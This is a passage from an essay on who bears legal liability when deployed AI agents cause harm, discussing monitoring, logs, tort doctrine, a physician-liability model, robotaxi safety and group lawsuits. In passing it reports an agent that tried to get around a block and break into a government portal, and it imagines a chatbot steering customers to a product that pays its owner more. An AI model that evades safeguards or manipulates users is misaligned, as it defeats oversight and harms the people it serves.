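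The hospital may not know them unless it samples the agent's choices sensibly. If the staff check 1,000 of the 50,000 choices at random, they have an 82% chance of finding none of the ten. With the same number of checks, they could look at every substitute. The hospital should concentrate its checks where a mistake could injure someone, and use a smaller random sample to estimate how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, just as a random sample would reveal UnitedHealth's true error rate.

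Both depend on good records. For each choice, the hospital should log the instructions, the products the agent considered, the information it had about them, the model version, and any human approval. The vendor should log changes to the model and any exchanges with other companies' agents, and the contract should require it to hand over those records. Otherwise the hospital, like the plaintiffs in Mobley, could know which tool was used but have no data. Good logs would also let the hospital run last month's 1,000 substitutions through an updated model before relying on it. If the new version picked latex 40 times instead of ten, the hospital could discover this before the change affected any patients.

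When the hospital finds a dangerous product, it should warn the wards that day, then tell the vendor and any regulator the law requires it to notify. It should not follow OpenAI, which wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, because a nurse might open the box in the meantime. The vendor needs the report because a small customer, like a small landlord using CrimSAFE, may see too few cases to recognize a pattern. A clinic that makes 500 choices a month would receive a dangerous substitute only about once every ten months.

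Someone at the hospital also needs the authority to stop the agent, or preferably only part of it. Halting all purchases could leave wards without supplies, whereas turning off substitutions would remove this danger and leave most orders unaffected. The hospital could decide in advance to turn off substitutions after one confirmed latex error and keep them off until staff find the cause. If the fault lies in the model, the vendor should be able to withdraw that version from every customer.

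Little of this is clearly required by law. Buying supplies is probably not one of the EU AI Act's high-risk uses, even though a mistake could injure a patient, so the act's duties to keep logs, assign oversight and suspend a dangerous system would not apply to the hospital. A court would consider negligence only after someone had an allergic reaction and sued. The hospital could then defend itself by showing that its staff had checked the substitutes and explaining how they missed one. If nobody had checked them, its remaining defense would be that the agent had made the choice, which AB 316 would not allow in California.

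## Is deploying the responsible act? The arguments compared

Even if the hospital cannot blame its agent, it is not obvious why the hospital should pay. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intent, anyone who uses a program might escape it. They would have courts judge the people and organizations behind the program, "including their choices to use AI in the first place", by objective standards such as reasonable care.

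### Replacing intent with reasonable care

A court could treat the program as if it had intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intent and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program acted reasonably. Courts already do something similar with people. A clumsy driver who tries hard is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have done better.

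Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. A financial adviser who must put clients' interests first has the same duty when software gives the advice. This part of their argument is hard to dispute, because otherwise companies could automate to avoid their obligations.

Ayres and Balkin also want to replace some intent tests with reasonable care, which would sometimes hold AI users to a stricter standard than people doing the same work themselves. In US law, a politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that it knew the story was false or was reckless about the truth. Courts require this because journalists who feared being sued over honest mistakes would publish less. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no freedom of speech to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. However, the person or company using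 the program can be. Suppose a small newspaper automatically publishes AI summaries of council meetings. Under their rule, the newspaper might be liable for a careless error about the mayor, although the same error by a reporter would be protected.

Their proposal for copyright comes closer to judging aggregate behavior. A court would ask whether the AI company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filtering outputs and responding to complaints, rather than judge every output that resembles someone's work. If the company had, its use of the material would be lawful even if some copying remained. Applied to deployers, this test would be the conduct reading of the responsible act. It would also leave people harmed by the remaining mistakes without compensation, which is easier to accept for a copied paragraph than for an injury.

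### Tracing harm back to an earlier choice

Philosophers have debated a related problem since Andreas Matthias published *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot be held responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause. He told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

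One reply is that a person can be responsible for harm because of a decision they made while they still had control. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel cannot steer away from a cyclist, but she knew a seizure was possible, weighed that risk against her wish to drive, and got into the car. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses this example to argue that a person can be responsible without control at the moment of harm, and applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. Zoe Porter likewise traces responsibility for unforeseen harm to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system.

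These arguments concern moral responsibility, so they do not settle who should pay. And if the driver's doctor had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, few people would blame her for the accident. Tracing leads back to her decision to drive, but we still have to judge whether that decision was reasonable. That supports the conduct reading more than the sufficiency reading, under which choosing to drive would be enough to make her responsible.

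*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Experience narrows that gap. Before 2026, a company might not have expected an agent researching medical spending to break into a government portal. After OpenAI's disclosure, a deployer can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen an agent trying to get around a block.

The philosopher John Danaher suggests that responsibility gaps may sometimes be good, The Irish Times reports. One argument for tolerating them is that engineers can correct a faulty system without anyone being blamed or punished. But somebody has to look for the fault and pay for the correction. UnitedHealth, for example, could review a sample of the denials that nobody appealed, but it has less reason to if it never has to pay for the mistakes it would find.

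### A hundred expected harms

Suppose a company's agent takes a million actions a year, and one in 10,000 seriously harms someone. The company should expect about 100 harms a year. If the mistakes are independent, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, and a year without any harm is practically impossible. Each action is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the company does not know who the victims will be. Matthias is right that nobody can predict the individual harms, but, as with Air Canada's chatbot, the company can predict the total.

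This might seem to make the harm intentional, because the company fits the literal wording of a rule that Ayres and Balkin quote from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of US case law. The rule treats people as wanting a result if they act knowing that it is "certain, or substantially certain" to follow.

Courts do not usually apply the rule this way. The Restatement (Third) would limit it to cases where the defendant knows the harm will fall on a particular person, or on someone in a small group in a limited area. A developer planning a dozen skyscrapers can be almost sure some construction workers will be injured, but does not intend to injure them.

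One reason for the limit is that statistical certainty depends on the size of the business. If 1,000 companies each took 1,000 actions with the same agent, they would also cause about 100 harms in total. But each company would have only about a 10% chance of causing any, so none could be substantially certain of harm. A rule based on statistical certainty would treat the large company as an intentional wrongdoer and the small ones as innocent, even though all took the same risk per action.

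Calling the harm intentional could also hurt the 100 victims, because liability insurance generally excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so the company's insurer might refuse to pay. And while a court in a negligence case can consider whether the agent prevented more harm than it caused when deciding if using it was reasonable, a court applying an intent rule would not.

The rule could still apply to a deployer that learns who is in danger. Suppose the hospital discovers that its agent has sent latex gloves to a ward where one patient is severely allergic, and leaves them there. If staff are practically certain to use the gloves on that patient, a court could treat the injury as intended.

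In other cases, knowledge of the total harm can still be evidence of negligence, because a precaution that costs too much for one action may be cheap when its cost is spread over a million. In Grimshaw v. Ford (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford after evidence that managers knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and knew of cheap ways to reduce the danger. A company might conclude that it is safer not to measure harm, so courts and regulators also need to treat a failure to monitor as a fault.

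### What deployers know and what developers can fix

The strongest objection to blaming deployers is that they may know little about the system and have little control over it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and may not have known that the other agents existed. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts divide blame among developers, deployers and users by examining what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had.

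A deployer still controls its agent's tasks, tools and permissions, and it can refuse to buy a system that the vendor will not explain. The objection is therefore strong against the sufficiency reading but weaker against the conduct reading, under which a court would ask only what this deployer could reasonably have known and done. The user who wanted a market report might have a good defense the first time, but not after ten complaints about copying.

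Developers may also be able to prevent some harms more cheaply than deployers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that a flaw in a model can reach every deployment at once, because all the copies share it. If 200 clinics each spent $5,000 checking for such a flaw, they would spend $1 million in total. If the developer could correct it once for $50,000, making only the clinics responsible would be wasteful.

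The clinics may not get the model corrected by refusing to buy it, because each may wait for the others to complain and none may be a big enough customer to influence the developer. The case for holding the developer liable for a shared flaw is therefore strong. It does not cover a clinic that lets the agent change prescriptions without approval, because the developer may never learn that it has done so. Singhal would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, so the developer would answer for the flaw and the clinic for the permission.

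*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes strict or no-fault liability for the whole enterprise when nobody can separate the causes of an injury. Victims would not have to work out which agent or instruction went wrong. But a deployer that had taken every sensible precaution might pay as much for a given injury as one that had taken none. It would still have a reason to take precautions if they reduced the number of injuries and it paid for each one. That reason would disappear if every company paid the same flat fee into a compensation fund.

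### Small users and benefits that go to others

Liability may discourage small organizations from using AI even when it would help. Suppose a clinic's agent takes 1,000 actions a year, with the same risk of one harm in 10,000 actions, and each harm costs $300,000. The clinic's cost would average $30,000 a year, but it would pay nothing in nine years out of ten and might go bankrupt in the year a harm occurred.

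Insurance can turn that risk into a regular premium. The premium might still discourage the clinic too much from using the agent, depending on what the clinic pays for mistakes now. If its staff caused two harms per 10,000 actions and the clinic already paid for them, its average cost without the agent would be $60,000, and switching to the agent would save it $30,000. If patients rarely sued over the staff's mistakes but often sued over the agent's, the clinic might keep relying on its staff because that was cheaper, even though it was more dangerous.

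A second distortion arises when other people receive much of the benefit. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers this one of the few distinctive problems AI poses for tort law, which he thinks otherwise needs only limited changes. A clinic that screens patients for an infectious disease also protects their families and coworkers, who do not pay it. If the clinic must pay for every mistake but receives only part of the benefit, it may screen too few patients. A subsidy would address this more directly than an exemption from liability, and the clinic would still have a reason to avoid mistakes.

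### When liability keeps a useful tool from patients

A US federal health care rule comes close to making deployment the responsible act. Since 2024, it has barred providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the clinical algorithms they use. When the health department proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed but could be liable for decisions they made in reliance on them. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although federal agencies have stopped prioritizing disparate-impact enforcement.

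In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) built a mathematical model of how such liability could affect patients. A physician chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right, and can consult an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. She knows the tool's accuracy for each group. If she follows its advice for a disadvantaged patient and the treatment is wrong, she faces an extra legal cost. She does not face this cost if she makes the same mistake without the tool, or if the tool is equally accurate for both groups.

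In the model, the physician consults the tool only if her confidence in her own choice is below

p − k − (1 − p)L

where p is the tool's accuracy, k is the cost of using it after any payment she receives, and L is the legal cost of a wrong answer. Both costs are fractions of the value of the right treatment, adjusted for how much she cares about her own interests.

Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time for advantaged patients and 80% for disadvantaged patients, and k is 0.05. Without liability, the physician consults it for advantaged patients when she is less than 85% confident, and for disadvantaged patients when she is less than 75% confident. Luan and colleagues assume that her confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so she uses the tool for 70% of advantaged patients and 50% of disadvantaged patients.

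Now let L be 0.5 for disadvantaged patients. Her threshold for them falls to 65%, and she uses the tool for only 30% of them. If she is 70% confident about one of these patients, she doesn't use the tool, even though it would raise the chance of the right treatment to 80%. The rule is meant to protect disadvantaged patients, but it has raised this patient's chance of getting the wrong treatment from 20% to 30%.

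The result depends heavily on the assumption that only mistakes made with AI carry the extra cost. If the physician faced the same cost for every wrong treatment of a disadvantaged patient, with or without AI, then by the same calculation she would use the tool for about 53% of these patients, slightly more than with no liability. The model leaves out malpractice law, which can already make a physician pay for a mistake made without AI. For deployers, the model supports the view that liability should be no lighter for human mistakes than for comparable AI mistakes, more than the view that liability is harmful.

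The effect can also reverse as liability grows. In the model, the developer earns a fee each time a physician uses the tool, so it loses money when physicians avoid it. At higher liability, the developer invests more in accuracy for disadvantaged patients and eventually makes the tool equally accurate for both groups, and use for disadvantaged patients recovers. This supports the argument that liability for deployers can influence developers, though only if deployers can see the difference in accuracy and their purchases matter to the developer.

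Requiring equal accuracy can still backfire. Luan and colleagues assume that accuracy costs more to improve for the disadvantaged group, perhaps because there is less data about them. A developer may then meet the requirement by making the tool much less accurate for one group and only slightly more accurate for the other. If physicians are paid for using AI, they may use the tool even when it does not help, leaving both groups worse off. The model is theoretical, so it shows that these effects are possible, not how large they are in real hospitals. A deployer that instead chooses among tools according to their racial gaps may face the equal-protection objection.

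### Robotaxis and the value of a good record

Human decision-makers may be worse than the system that replaces them. The best evidence comes from robotaxis, because people already record crashes and miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

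The crash reports come from a federal database, but Waymo's own staff did the analysis and had to use judgment in matching human drivers to the same roads. The results are also weak evidence about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, and they would have none about one time in five by chance. The figures cover only Waymo's cars.

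A good safety record is a strong argument for allowing robotaxis on the road, but a weak one for refusing to compensate someone whom a robotaxi injures by running a red light. Suppose a fleet injures 20 people in a year in which human drivers would have injured 100. The fleet has spared 80 people from injury, but the 20 it injured still have hospital bills to pay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in Teal.

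Making the fleet pay for the 20 injuries it causes need not discourage the safer technology. If each injury costs $500,000, the fleet would owe $10 million, while human drivers would have caused 100 injuries costing $50 million. But human drivers often do not pay the full cost. California requires them to carry only $30,000 of coverage per injured person, and many have few other assets. If victims could collect only that much, the 100 injuries would cost the drivers $3 million, less than the safer fleet would owe. The better solution is to make human drivers carry more insurance, because letting the fleet pay less would leave its victims undercompensated too.

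A fleet's record, like the airline chatbot's accuracy, can be good overall but bad in one situation. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Their low overall crash rate did not justify leaving that fault in place.

Even when the company has done nothing wrong, it may owe the victim an explanation as well as money. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a truck driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous to drive on as if nothing had happened. Kiener argues that people must answer for harm they cause if they had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. They must acknowledge their part and explain what happened and what precautions they took. When AI causes harm, many people may have to do this, including engineers, testers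 and users. A robotaxi company with an excellent record would still owe an injured cyclist an explanation, and it would need good logs to give one.

### The UK's authorized company

Britain has tried to separate the question of whether a self-driving car is safe enough to use from the question of who pays when it injures someone. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a car to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be reputable, financially sound and able to meet its obligations, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorization. The act's safety principles must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver.

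Under the British rule, a person sitting in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, naming the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious person to hold responsible for a crash. The British rule is more sensible for most occupants. They choose to use the car, but they cannot inspect its software, and the government has told them it is safe to let the car drive.

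A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, so the act also provides for licensed operators that oversee journeys. The authorized company is responsible for the driving, and the operator, which is closer to a deployer, is responsible for tasks such as monitoring the car and responding when it breaks down. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer generally pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not have to prove which company made the mistake.

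The government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the 2024 act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so the arrangement has little track record. It would also be hard to copy for a hiring screen. A crash is obvious and has an identifiable victim, and drivers already have compulsory insurance, whereas a woman rejected by a screen may never know that anything went wrong.

### Group suits when everyone uses the same system

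People harmed by AI may need to sue together because their individual claims are too expensive to prove. If a claim is worth $50,000 and the technical experts cost $200,000, nobody will bring it alone. If 100 people share the cost, each pays $2,000.

One shared system makes this easier, as the contrast between Wal-Mart's managers and Workday's tool shows. The same is true outside hiring. Tenants who sued over RealPage's rent-setting software said that landlords who had once set rents separately were now using one system to raise them together. The landlords replied that the software only made recommendations, so each landlord still made its own decision. As in the suits over Workday and CrimSAFE, much depends on how often customers departed from the software's output.

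Personalization, by contrast, makes a group suit harder when a chatbot replaces a web page. If Air Canada had printed the wrong refund rule on its website, every customer would have read the same words. A chatbot may phrase the rule differently each time, and one customer's follow-up question may lead it to correct the mistake. Many language models also vary their answers at random, so two people who ask the same question can receive different advice. In a claim based on misleading statements, a court may therefore have to examine what each customer read and whether she relied on it. Replacing phone staff with a chatbot may not make a group suit harder, since their answers varied too.

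Random variation also makes it harder to prove who was harmed. Suppose an investment chatbot favors a product that earns the chatbot's owner a higher fee. An expert runs one customer's conversation 100 times through the original chatbot, which recommends the product 60 times, and 100 times through a corrected version, which recommends it 40 times. If the correction only removes recommendations and never adds them, the chance that the fault caused her recommendation is 20 in 60, or one in three. A court that required her to prove that the fault more likely than not caused it would reject her claim, and might reject every other customer's for the same reason. Dividing the total loss caused by the fault among the customers would give each a third of her loss. That calculation still assumes that the expert can replay the conversation fairly, but a different early answer might have led the customer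 to ask different questions.

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by basing liability on an earlier decision that affected everyone, such as how a developer trained the system or whether a deployer tested it. They can go further and make the use itself unlawful. Massachusetts forbids employers to require lie-detector tests. In Baker v. CVS, a job applicant argued that the company broke this law by using AI to assess honesty in video interviews. On that theory, applicants would need to prove only that the software amounted to a lie detector and that CVS had used it on them, not that it had judged them wrongly or kept them from getting a job.

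This comes close to the sufficiency reading, and it makes proof much easier. But federal courts may still require a concrete injury. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages. People who were subjected to an unlawful AI system but suffered no further consequence could face the same obstacle, though some state courts are more open to such claims.

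The company's liability could also be unrelated to the harm. Suppose each of the agent's million actions affects a different person, and the 100 people it harms lose $10,000 each. Compensating them would cost the company $1 million. A law that awarded $100 to everyone affected would cost it $100 million, yet each injured person would receive only 1% of their loss. That may be reasonable for a practice the legislature wants to stop, such as testing applicants with a lie detector. With a useful agent, the company would mostly be paying for the 999,900 actions that harmed nobody.
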